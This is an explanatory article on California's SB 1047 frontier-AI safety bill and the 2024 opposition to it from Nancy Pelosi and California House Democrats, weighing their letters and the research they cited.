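# The opposition of Nancy Pelosi and California House Democrats to SB 1047

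## What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that build the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Frontier models are among the most capable of their time and are very expensive to train. The state legislature passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and the governor vetoed it a month later. Some of its most prominent opponents were Democratic members of the US Congress from California, who had no vote on the bill but pressed state leaders to stop it.

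Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, could sign or veto it. Zoe Lofgren, a US representative from San Jose, led the congressional opposition. In 2024 she was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, whose responsibilities include AI research and standards. Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, represented San Francisco in Congress, so she and Wiener answered to many of the same voters.

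The bill's text changed ten times between February and late August, so careful descriptions of it can disagree because they cover versions from different months. The version that reached Newsom was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

### Which models the bill covered

In that final version, the main duties applied only to "covered models", which were those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) at a cost of more than $100 million. The developer estimated the cost from average cloud prices when training began. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist" in its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

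From 2027, a state agency could have raised or lowered the computing threshold, but not the $100 million cost threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. Because computing tends to get cheaper, a new model of a given size would eventually have cost less than that to train, and the bill would not have covered it, however capable it was.

The bill had a separate rule for derivative models, such as those made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on one's own data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. Anyone who spent less would have had none of those duties. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care over the risks of derivative models as well as those of its own model.

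The $10 million figure was added only in August, and it would have mattered less at first than it seems. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3×10^25 cost about $30 million, so the computing threshold alone would have excluded a $10 million project. The dollar floor would have kept such projects excluded once prices fell or the agency lowered the computing threshold. Read literally, the final definition counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave cheaper versions in no category. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* treats any modified version as a derivative, which was presumably the intention.

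All of this concerned one class of danger, which the bill called critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same toll from a model that acts with little human oversight, in ways that would be a crime if a person did them;
- other harms of comparable severity.

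The bill's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's model had not materially contributed to. Other bills addressed privacy and misinformation, which some critics thought more pressing.

### What a developer had to do

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol was the bill's central requirement. It had to explain how the company would test for critical harm, how the tests accounted for later modification by other people, and when the company would order a shutdown. The bill did not prescribe particular tests, but the protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The company would also have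 had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year, and publish a copy. It could redact trade secrets, confidential information, and anything dangerous to reveal, but the state attorney general could request the full version.

A second set of duties applied before release. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model and could use it internally only for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

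The shutdown requirement, which opponents called a "kill switch", would have required developers to be able to halt the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and derivative under their control. The limit to copies under the developer's control was important for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run (the letters of 2024 call them "open source"). The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that a copy on someone else's machine is outside the developer's control, so the requirement did not cover it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had read the bill the same way in June, but the text at that time did not say so explicitly. For derivatives, which included unmodified copies, it limited the requirement to those "controlled by a developer", but it put no such limit on the covered model itself. The final text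 applied the limit to both.

After releasing a model, the developer would have had to have an independent auditor examine its compliance each year from 1 January 2026, and publish the audit report with the same kinds of redaction. A senior officer would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. The developer would also have had 72 hours to report any safety incident to the attorney general. A safety incident was defined as an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model acting without a user's request.

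Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had a smaller set of duties. They would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut off their access.

SB 1047 would have required developers to consider guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes voluntary guidance on AI risk. California's audit rules would have had to be consistent with that guidance. The bill would not have applied where federal law preempted it.

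### Enforcement, whistleblowers and CalCompute

Only the attorney general could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just over the threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions. People injured by a model would keep any claims they had under existing law.

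The whistleblower clauses barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who went to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner. An employee could report an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if the company had broken no law, and even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover. Contractors and unpaid safety advisers counted as employees. Developers also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to the person who complained.

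The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who could not afford computing on that scale, preferably within the University of California. The bill's critics in Congress supported this provision. It called only for a 14-member consortium to draw up a plan for the cluster by January 2026, and even that depended on the legislature funding it in a later budget.

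### The amendments of 15 August 2024

On 15 August Wiener announced many changes to the bill. The San Francisco AI company Anthropic had asked for several of them in July, above all that the state hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused instead of enforcing rules before any harm occurred. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

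The version before the changes is the 3 July text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Nathan Calvin described the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the three advocacy groups that sponsored the bill. Four of the changes matter most to the dispute that followed.

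| | Text of 3 July | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of care | The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer had to take "reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
| False statements | A senior officer certified compliance under penalty of perjury | The officer signed a statement of compliance; the perjury penalty went, and existing law on false filings applied |
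| State agency | A new Frontier Model Division would receive safety documents, issue guidance and charge fees | No new division; documents went to the attorney general, and the existing Government Operations Agency took over thresholds, guidance and audit rules |
| Attorney general's power before harm | Civil penalties for any violation; injunctions only after harm or at imminent risk | Civil penalties for breaking the safety rules only after harm or at imminent risk; no such condition on injunctions |

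Press accounts tended to blur the change in the last row. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could seek a penalty for bodily injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, even without a catastrophe. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* therefore overstated the retreat when it reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, though the state could still ask a company to stop a dangerous operation. On paper, injunctions became easier to seek because the amended text dropped the express requirement of harm or imminent risk. Calvin notes that California courts grant them only against acts that threaten irreparable injury, so they remained hard to obtain. The attorney general did lose the power to fine a developer whose protocol was inadequate but whose model had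 not harmed or threatened anyone. This mattered because most of the bill's duties applied before anything went wrong.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" is harder to weigh. The July text already specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. But it concerned the result rather than the developer's conduct, so a company that had done everything a careful developer would do, and still could not vouch for its model, might have failed the old test and passed the new one. Reasonable care is also the usual standard in negligence law, so courts know how to apply it. The final text kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but narrowed it. In July the ban applied if the model "can" cause or enable the harm, and in the final text only if it "will" cause or materially enable it.

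Some changes made the bill stricter. The July version would have required developers to send their protocols to the new division but not to publish them, and it had delayed the audits until 2028. Other changes spared developers work by dropping requirements to specify their tests before training began and to publish uniform prices. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers. His criticism is hard to defend on enforcement, but he had more of a case on open models, because the $10 million floor would have changed little at first.

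### Why the opposition came in August

A California bill must pass both the Senate and the Assembly, and if the second house amends it, the first must agree to the changes. The governor can then sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. In 2024, the committees that review bills for cost had until 16 August to send them to the floor, the session ended on 31 August, and the governor had until 30 September to decide, according to the member calendar of CSAC, the association of California's counties.

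SB 1047 had passed the Senate in May and two Assembly committees by early July. FastDemocracy's bill history, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, shows that the Assembly Appropriations Committee put it on the suspense file, a holding list for bills that cost the state money, on 7 August. The committee released it on 15 August by 11 votes to 3. The members of Congress wrote to Wiener, who could still change the text, on 7 August; to Newsom on 15 August; and to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, whose members had yet to vote, on 19 August. Pelosi issued a public statement on 16 August. The legislature did not print the amended bill until 19 August, so the only official text in circulation when the letter to Newsom and Pelosi's statement appeared was the 3 July version.

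## The letters and the statement of August 2024

### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

Writing as the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, Lofgren (2024) told Wiener on 7 August that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills, but felt obliged to comment on SB 1047 now that it had moved more quickly than she expected. She objected that the science of AI safety was too immature to support the bill's requirements, and that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected present ones. She also argued that it would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models and push AI businesses out of California.

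Lofgren urged the legislature to put the bill aside "for further study and consideration". The two-year session ended on 31 August, so a bill put aside that month would have died, and Wiener would have had to introduce a new one the next year. Unlike Anthropic, Lofgren proposed no amendments. She supported two parts of the bill, CalCompute and the whistleblower protections, and wrote that she was confident of Wiener's good intentions.

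Wiener answered four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that he had first heard of her concerns when his staff received the letter, and he offered to discuss the bill with her at any time. He disputed all of her main objections and called some of her claims, including her account of the shutdown requirement, "factually inaccurate".

Lofgren's remark about the bill's speed puzzled Wiener. He had published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February, and by August it had passed four policy committees, a fiscal committee and a floor vote. The dates support him. Lofgren wrote more than two months after the Senate passed the bill and nine days before the Assembly's deadline for fiscal committees, which left little time for the conversation he was offering.

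### Khanna's statement

Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, issued his own statement on 13 August. Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps* reprinted much of it. Khanna agreed "wholeheartedly" that legislation was needed and appreciated the intention behind SB 1047. But he thought the bill "as currently written" would be ineffective, punish individual entrepreneurs and small businesses, and hurt innovation in California.

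Khanna offered three priorities instead: clear labels on AI-generated products, stronger privacy rules to make misinformation harder to spread and target, and antitrust rules so that people would not depend on one or two platforms for information. None of these would have done much about the weapons and cyberattacks that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. He was fairly open about addressing different problems, since the risks he listed were misinformation, deepfakes and widening wealth inequality.

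The phrase "as currently written" suggests that Khanna might have accepted a different bill, and his later comments support this. In September 2025, Newsom was considering SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor bill, which requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information. Khanna called it a "strong start" and said that revisions had avoided "downstream excessive liability", according to The Hill's *‘We have no peers’*. So in 2024 he seems to have objected more to the liability SB 1047 would have imposed on developers than to the idea of a state law.

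### The members' letter

Two days after his statement, Khanna joined Lofgren and six other California Democrats in a letter asking Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, which the Assembly had not yet voted on. They opened by admitting that it was "somewhat unusual" for sitting members of Congress to give their views on state legislation, according to a San Francisco Chronicle article that Government Technology ran as *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

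The Chronicle named only four of the eight signers (Lofgren, Khanna, Anna Eshoo and Scott Peters). Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* adds Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. The Chronicle also described the signers as members of the House Science Committee, but most of them were not. Eshoo had once served on it, but by 2024 she was on Energy and Commerce, as were Peters, Cárdenas and Barragán. Khanna sat on Armed Services and on Oversight, Bera on Foreign Affairs and on Intelligence, and Correa on Judiciary and on Homeland Security. Of the eight, only Lofgren could speak for the Science Committee's Democrats.

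California had 40 Democrats in the House at the time, so the signers were a fifth of them.

Much of the letter seems to have come from Lofgren's earlier letter to Wiener, in which she called his bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable AI risks". In the passage that Roll Call quotes, the eight called it "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and used the same words about demonstrable risks. Both letters also warned of "unnecessary risks" to California's economy. The eight added some material, including an argument that developers could not certify how people would use their models without intruding on those people's privacy. Given the overlap, the letter is better evidence that seven colleagues were willing to put their names to Lofgren's assessment than that all eight assessed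 the bill separately.

They also praised parts of the bill. Gandhi's *Setting the Record Straight*, an open reply on behalf of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 1047, noted that the signers said they supported CalCompute. After the veto, another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to Pelosi and to members who had asked for the veto. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* reported that the group urged them to take the lead in Congress on the provisions they had said they supported, with whistleblower protection at the top of its list.

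The eight members sent their letter to Newsom before the committee vote of 15 August, so they were asking him to veto a bill whose final text they had not seen. That was reasonable if they thought no likely amendment would fix the bill, but someone would have to review it again once the changes were public.

### Pelosi's statement

Pelosi did not sign the members' letter. On 16 August she published a statement on her congressional website, and Longterm Wiki's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* preserves most of the text. The statement begins with the work that President Biden and Congress had done on AI, including the House's bipartisan task force, whose co-chairs were both Californians. In the phrase that made the headlines, she wrote that many members of Congress considered the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She also called it "more harmful than helpful"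 to the aim of having California lead in AI while protecting consumers, data and intellectual property.

Pelosi did not say which provisions she thought ill informed, and she did not discuss the amendments that Wiener had announced the day before. She offered very little argument of her own against the bill and relied on other people to make the case. She cited Lofgren's letter to Wiener and the members' letter to Newsom, and she referred readers to Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised the bill in Fortune ten days earlier.

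She also did not explicitly ask the Assembly to defeat the bill or the governor to veto it, and she addressed the statement to nobody in particular. She came closest to a request near the end, when she said that the legislature had many other AI proposals before it and that reviewing them all would help the state find "the best path forward". Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quotes this passage along with her hope that "small entrepreneurs and academia", rather than the largest technology companies, would dominate the field. She praised only the bill's intentions.

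Wiener replied that he had "enormous respect" for Pelosi but strongly disagreed with her, according to TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as ‘ill-informed’*. He repeated that the bill would require only the largest developers to carry out safety tests they had already promised.

### The letter to Rivas

After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote about the bill again, in a letter to Rivas dated 19 August. They acknowledged that the changes had made the bill clearer and more flexible, but wrote that the legislature should not approve it "in its current form" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They sent a copy to Newsom and had already shared the members' letter with Rivas, so both men had both requests.

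This was the only one of the congressional texts to deal with the amended bill, and it came with a memo by the Science Committee's Democratic staff on the amendments. The timing of the analysis is a little uncertain, because the letter says that Wiener and the Assembly had improved the bill "yesterday". That would fit a letter drafted on 16 August, the day after the committee vote, but not one written on 19 August.

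Lofgren and Eshoo again supported the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, though they noted that nobody had settled how to pay for CalCompute. They also welcomed the public reporting by developers that the amendments had introduced, saying it would make the risks of frontier models easier to see. They still opposed the core of the bill, which was the duty to take reasonable care against critical harm and the liability that went with it.

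The letter argues that states should defer to Congress on this subject, an objection that no amendment to the bill could have met. Its phrase "in its current form" nevertheless implies that further amendments might have won over the signatories. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024) reports that Lofgren said on the day of the veto that the issue "should be handled at the federal level". Her position was less open to compromise than Khanna's, although both had signed the letter to Newsom.

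### The members who kept out of it

California had 31 Democrats in the House besides Pelosi and the eight signers. None of them appears to have taken a public side on SB 1047 in August 2024, and no member of Congress from California appears to have endorsed it. Some of the 31 may have been neutral, and others may have followed the custom of leaving state bills to the state.

The most interesting non-signer is Ted Lieu, a Los Angeles Democrat who co-chaired the AI task force that Pelosi mentioned. He had as good a claim as Lofgren to speak on AI for House Democrats. His views on state regulation are clearer from a later dispute over whether Congress should override state AI laws. In December 2025, Lieu said he was not opposed to this in principle but wanted a reasonable federal standard first, because state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing", as Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep.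 Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025) reported. That shows some tolerance for state rules while Congress has none of its own, but it does not establish what he thought of SB 1047 sixteen months earlier.

### How unusual the intervention was

Members of Congress have reasons to stay out of state legislation. They have no vote in the California legislature and no formal part in a governor's decision to sign or veto a bill. They also depend on good relations with state politicians of their own party, who share their voters and often want their seats. Wiener told The New Republic (*The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, 2025) that the letter to Newsom was "very odd" and that members of Congress had never lobbied against any of his other bills.

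They had, however, lobbied in favor of bills. In March 2023, 36 California Democrats in the House wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature about ACA 5, a proposal to remove Proposition 8, the 2008 ban on same-sex marriage, from the state constitution. In the letter, Takano, Garcia and colleagues (2023) called the repeal "a necessary and long overdue step towards national equality". Pelosi signed it, as did all of the eight except Correa. Pelosi had also appeared beside Wiener at a press conference in September 2018 to support his state net neutrality bill (Pelosi, 2018, *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*).

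The members fairly described their letter as "somewhat unusual," though most of them had commented on a pending state bill the year before. The August 2024 letter was different because it tried to stop a bill, and one by a fellow Democrat. The ACA 5 letter had carried almost no political risk, because nearly the whole delegation and the state leaders who received it agreed with it. Requesting a veto of SB 1047 put the eight in open conflict with Wiener and with the Assembly Democrats who were about to vote for his bill.

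State legislators also lobby Congress. In May 2025, more than 30 of them, from both parties, wrote to US House leaders and California's delegation to object to a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). But those legislators were defending their own authority, because the ban would have taken a power away from the states. SB 1047 took no power from Congress, which could still have passed a law to override it.

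### What influence members of Congress have

Members of Congress have only one formal power over a state bill, which is to override it with federal law. Gandhi told the eight and Pelosi that if they thought state action was inappropriate, they should write a federal law on the same risks. But Congress had passed no such law and the California session had two weeks left, so the members could not stop SB 1047 this way in time and had to rely on informal influence.

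Pelosi's statement needed little detail to be influential, partly because of her standing in the party. She had led the House Democrats for two decades, and TechCrunch expected her seniority to give her opinion weight with California politicians even though she had no official say on the bill.

Lofgren's influence rested more on expertise. She and Eshoo described their credentials at length in their letter to Rivas. They had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, one of the first federal laws on AI, and the Science Committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 with the risks of AI as a major focus. The committee's Democratic staff, mainly scientists, engineers and legal and policy experts, had advised them on the bill. Few state legislators could match this experience on the science. It was less of an advantage in judging what SB 1047 would require of a developer, which anyone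 could check against the text and which Wiener and his staff had worked on for a year.

The letters also helped other opponents of the bill. Within two days of Lofgren's letter, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) was promoting it under a headline that listed a "Leading Calif. Democrat" among those against SB 1047. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* cites both Lofgren's letter and Khanna's statement. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship, so criticism from well-known Democrats helped these groups more than further criticism from industry would have.

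The members could also offer Newsom political cover. A Democratic governor who vetoes a safety bill passed by a Democratic legislature can be accused of giving in to technology companies. That accusation is easier to answer if eight Democrats in Congress have asked him in writing for the veto and Pelosi, the most famous Democrat in San Francisco, has criticised the bill. Newsom generally took no position on bills before they reached him, so the eight could not expect a public reply, but they had access to him. Roll Call reported that Lofgren and Newsom sat together at the Democratic National Convention a few days after the letter.

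## The objection that the science of AI safety was not ready

Lofgren told Wiener that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". The eight members used almost the same words to Newsom a week later. Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". Their economic objections depend partly on this claim, because a burden on developers is harder to justify if it does little for public safety.

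The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. SB 1047 tied legal duties to tests and technical guidance, including guidance from NIST, that nobody had finished.
2. Without standardized tests, a developer could not confirm with any confidence whether its model might cause a critical harm.
3. The developer would have been liable anyway if it judged wrongly.
4. The law would therefore have rested on guesswork, and there was little reason to expect it to protect the public.

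Lofgren added a companion claim, that the bill chased hypothetical catastrophes and neglected harms that AI was already causing.

### What the bill asked developers to know

The first step is the weakest, at least as Lofgren put it. She wrote that the bill "requires firms to adhere to" voluntary guidance from industry and NIST that did not yet exist. Gandhi correctly replied that the bill contained no such requirement. Developers only had to consider the guidance and could depart from it, with reasons.

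Her claim may have come from an early draft. In its 2024 analysis of the bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed a defined term, "covered guidance", that included applicable NIST guidance and industry best practices. By June, the term no longer appeared in the list of developers' duties in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). Lofgren and Eshoo did not repeat the claim in their letter to Rivas.

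The second step is much harder to dismiss, and its importance depends on the version of the bill. The June text required developers to identify specific tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. If no existing test could give that assurance, it is hard to see how a developer could have complied. The final text required a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" the risk. A developer can take reasonable care with imperfect tools, so the August amendments answered a good part of the objection. Lofgren and Eshoo nevertheless repeated Lofgren's earlier sentence about underdeveloped "standards, benchmarks, and evaluations" almost word for word.

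Some of the difficulty remained after the amendments. With no settled tests, two conscientious companies might have reached different conclusions about what reasonable care required, and a court would have decided the question only afterwards. The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk had a similar problem. A cautious developer might have withheld a safe model because it could not rule out the risk, while a more confident one might have released a dangerous model because its tests missed the danger. Negligence law handles similar uncertainty in other new industries, but the first company sued would still have had to act without knowing how a court would rule.

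The letters cite this uncertainty only as a reason against the law. But if nobody can tell whether a model would help someone build a weapon, that is also a reason to be careful about releasing it. Lofgren's argument works only if the likely harm from a premature law was greater than the likely harm from a premature release. She supported that premise with the research she cited and her view that catastrophic risks were speculative.

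### Whether to wait for standards

Wiener replied that standards were not as lacking as Lofgren had claimed. In July 2024 NIST had published a detailed draft on managing the misuse of "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models that could be used for harm as well as good. He admitted that NIST had not yet finalised it. Gandhi also cited NIST guidance from that month, but wrote only that NIST had released it. Neither reply fully answers Lofgren's objection, because she had complained that there was no standardized test for whether a model was dangerous, and a draft of good practice only covers how a company should organise its testing.

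Wiener's second reply was stronger. He argued that the bill's duties to test for catastrophic capabilities and reduce the risks matched safety commitments the largest developers had already made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had made the same point in June, describing the assessments as procedures "these developers already claim to implement". Opponents who said the science was not ready therefore had to accept either that it was mature enough for some testing or that the companies' promises were worth little.

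Unlike a legal duty, however, a voluntary commitment largely lets the company decide what counts as keeping it, and carries no penalty when a test misses something. The commitments show that testing was feasible in 2024, but not whether the tests were good enough for a court to rely on.

Wiener also argued that a legislature that waits for standards to become "completely clear" will never legislate. Lofgren had not demanded complete clarity, but she did not say how much would be enough. Her letter asked only for more study, and after the veto she said that any framework "should be based on empirical data and fit for purpose", according to the House Science Committee Democrats. Legislators could not tell from either statement when the science would be ready, so Wiener had reason to worry that the same objection could be made every year.

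He said he had designed the bill for an immature field. Developers would choose and justify their own tests, and the bill referred to NIST and industry practice so that expectations could change as the field did. He mentioned licensing as the alternative, under which a government body approves a model before the company builds or releases it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended licensing to the US Senate in 2023. It would have depended far more on the state of the science, because officials would have needed to know in advance which tests to trust.

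Gandhi went further and argued that the law would push developers to improve the science. This is plausible because companies would have had to publish their protocols and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests. Lofgren and Eshoo accepted some of this reasoning when they welcomed the amended bill's public reporting. It is hard to argue that regulation must wait for evidence while accepting that a regulation would help produce it, unless the objection is only to the bill's liability provisions.

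### The research behind the letters

Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models. Her source was *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by 25 researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits. The paper examines a narrower question than her sentence suggests, which is how much open-weight models add to the risk that society already faces from closed models and older technology such as web search (their "marginal risk").

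To answer it, Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps that a complete analysis should contain: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, show what risk open models add, consider how hard the new risk would be to defend against, and state the assumptions. They compared seven earlier studies with this list, on subjects that included phishing, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They wrote that the gaps did not make the studies wrong, but that the studies on their own could not demonstrate an increased risk from open models.

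This supports Lofgren's sentence if read literally, since Kapoor and colleagues did find little evidence. It does not support the stronger impression her letter gives, that the danger was small, because research that cannot measure a risk cannot show that the risk is low. The researchers also set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over, so their paper offers no evidence about the "existential" risks that Lofgren criticized the bill for targeting. The models available to them in early 2024 were smaller than those the bill was written for. They expected the risk to change as models improved and acknowledged that their method could not account for dangers that nobody had yet thought of.

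The paper supports Lofgren's wider argument better than the claim she cited it for. A footnote cites two recent studies which found that language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. The paper's recommendations to policymakers also follow her preferred order, in which researchers first reduce the uncertainty and governments could then consider further measures if the added risk proved serious. The federal report on open-weight models that Lofgren cited likewise favoured monitoring over restrictions for the time being. When Kapoor and colleagues applied all six of their steps to two cases, they judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low and the added risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. These judgments fit her ranking of present harms above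 speculative ones fairly well, though the first case covered only one kind of cyber risk.

In their letter to Rivas, Lofgren and Eshoo cited other research to show that experts disagreed about the basics. They wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had "debunked" a report of "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. The analysis is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). In this literature, an emergent ability is one that small models lack and that appears abruptly and unpredictably in larger ones. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, developers might get no warning.

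Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a model has to produce an answer of five digits, and gets each digit right with probability *p*. If the marker gives credit only for a perfect answer, and the errors are roughly independent, the score is about *p*⁵. Then let the model improve steadily:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a perfect five-digit answer | Average number of wrong digits |
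|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The middle column seems to show an ability appearing suddenly, while the last column shows the same model improving at a constant rate.

They tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using multiplication and addition problems on which other researchers had reported sudden jumps. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, the jumps disappeared and the improvement was smooth. When they used more test questions, the small models, which had seemed unable to do the problems, performed slightly better than chance. They also reviewed claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and found that more than 92 percent appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. They then produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by scoring those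 models just as harshly.

"Debunked" is too strong. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones looked like artefacts. Lofgren and Eshoo also conflated emergent abilities with "sparks of artificial general intelligence", a phrase from a paper by Microsoft researchers on GPT-4. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test GPT-4, a later model, or cite that paper. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the work fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

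The paper does support a more modest version of the point. If the choice of scoring method can create or remove an apparent leap in ability, people who evaluate models can easily mislead themselves, and a law that relies on their results can rest on the same mistakes. But the paper's main finding is awkward for opponents of mandatory testing, because if abilities grow smoothly, a developer can forecast them by testing smaller models. Schaeffer drew this conclusion in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "we should be able to see it coming". SB 1047 made roughly the same assumption about dangerous capabilities.

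Some real tasks are all-or-nothing, which complicates the argument without helping either side much. A long laboratory procedure may fail if a single step is wrong, so a model that improves steadily at each step could still go quite quickly from useless to useful for the whole procedure. In that case the harsh score is the one that matters for safety, but evaluators would need the gentler one to anticipate the change.

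The letter's other source on disagreement among experts is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a short paper first written for a workshop in 2020. It compares three problems from a well-known list of AI safety problems with real failures, including IBM's unsuccessful Watson system for cancer care and fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles. None of the cases involved a large language model. The paper does show disagreement about what AI safety should cover, and it argues that researchers should test speculative accounts of danger against real cases, which is close to Lofgren's view. Its account of the Uber crash fits her position less well. Uber's managers could check on their test drivers' behaviour but rarely did, and investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". SB 1047 addressed that kind of failure by requiring senior staff to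 oversee compliance and auditors to check whether a company had followed its own protocol. Those requirements need much less science than predicting what a model can do.

### Hypothetical and present harms

The claim about neglected harms has two parts that are better judged separately. The first is that the dangers the bill addressed were hypothetical, and the second is that the bill drew attention away from real ones.

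The risks Lofgren considered real were misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and lost jobs. She and Eshoo later added scams. Wiener objected to the word "existential", writing that "Terminator" scenarios, whatever one thought of them, were not the focus of his bill. The bill's definition of critical harm mostly supports him, since a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage is far short of human extinction. But some of the bill's supporters also associated it with extinction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported the bill, had praised it as a framework for overseeing AI systems whose loss of control might result "in human extinction", quoting an open letter by current and former employees of AI companies. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that,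 as Roll Call noted, had gathered 350 signatures on a warning about existential risk.

Wiener called the risks addressed by the bill "well-documented", which was an overstatement in August 2024. Much of his evidence consisted of warnings from the developers, NIST, President Biden's executive order on AI and security experts. One of those experts had said that models went from "absolute crap" to "quite good" within a year. Nobody could point to a critical harm that a model had caused. But a law meant to prevent mass casualties cannot sensibly wait until some have occurred. Calling the risks "hypothetical" does not help to decide whether the warning signs justified the bill's particular burdens.

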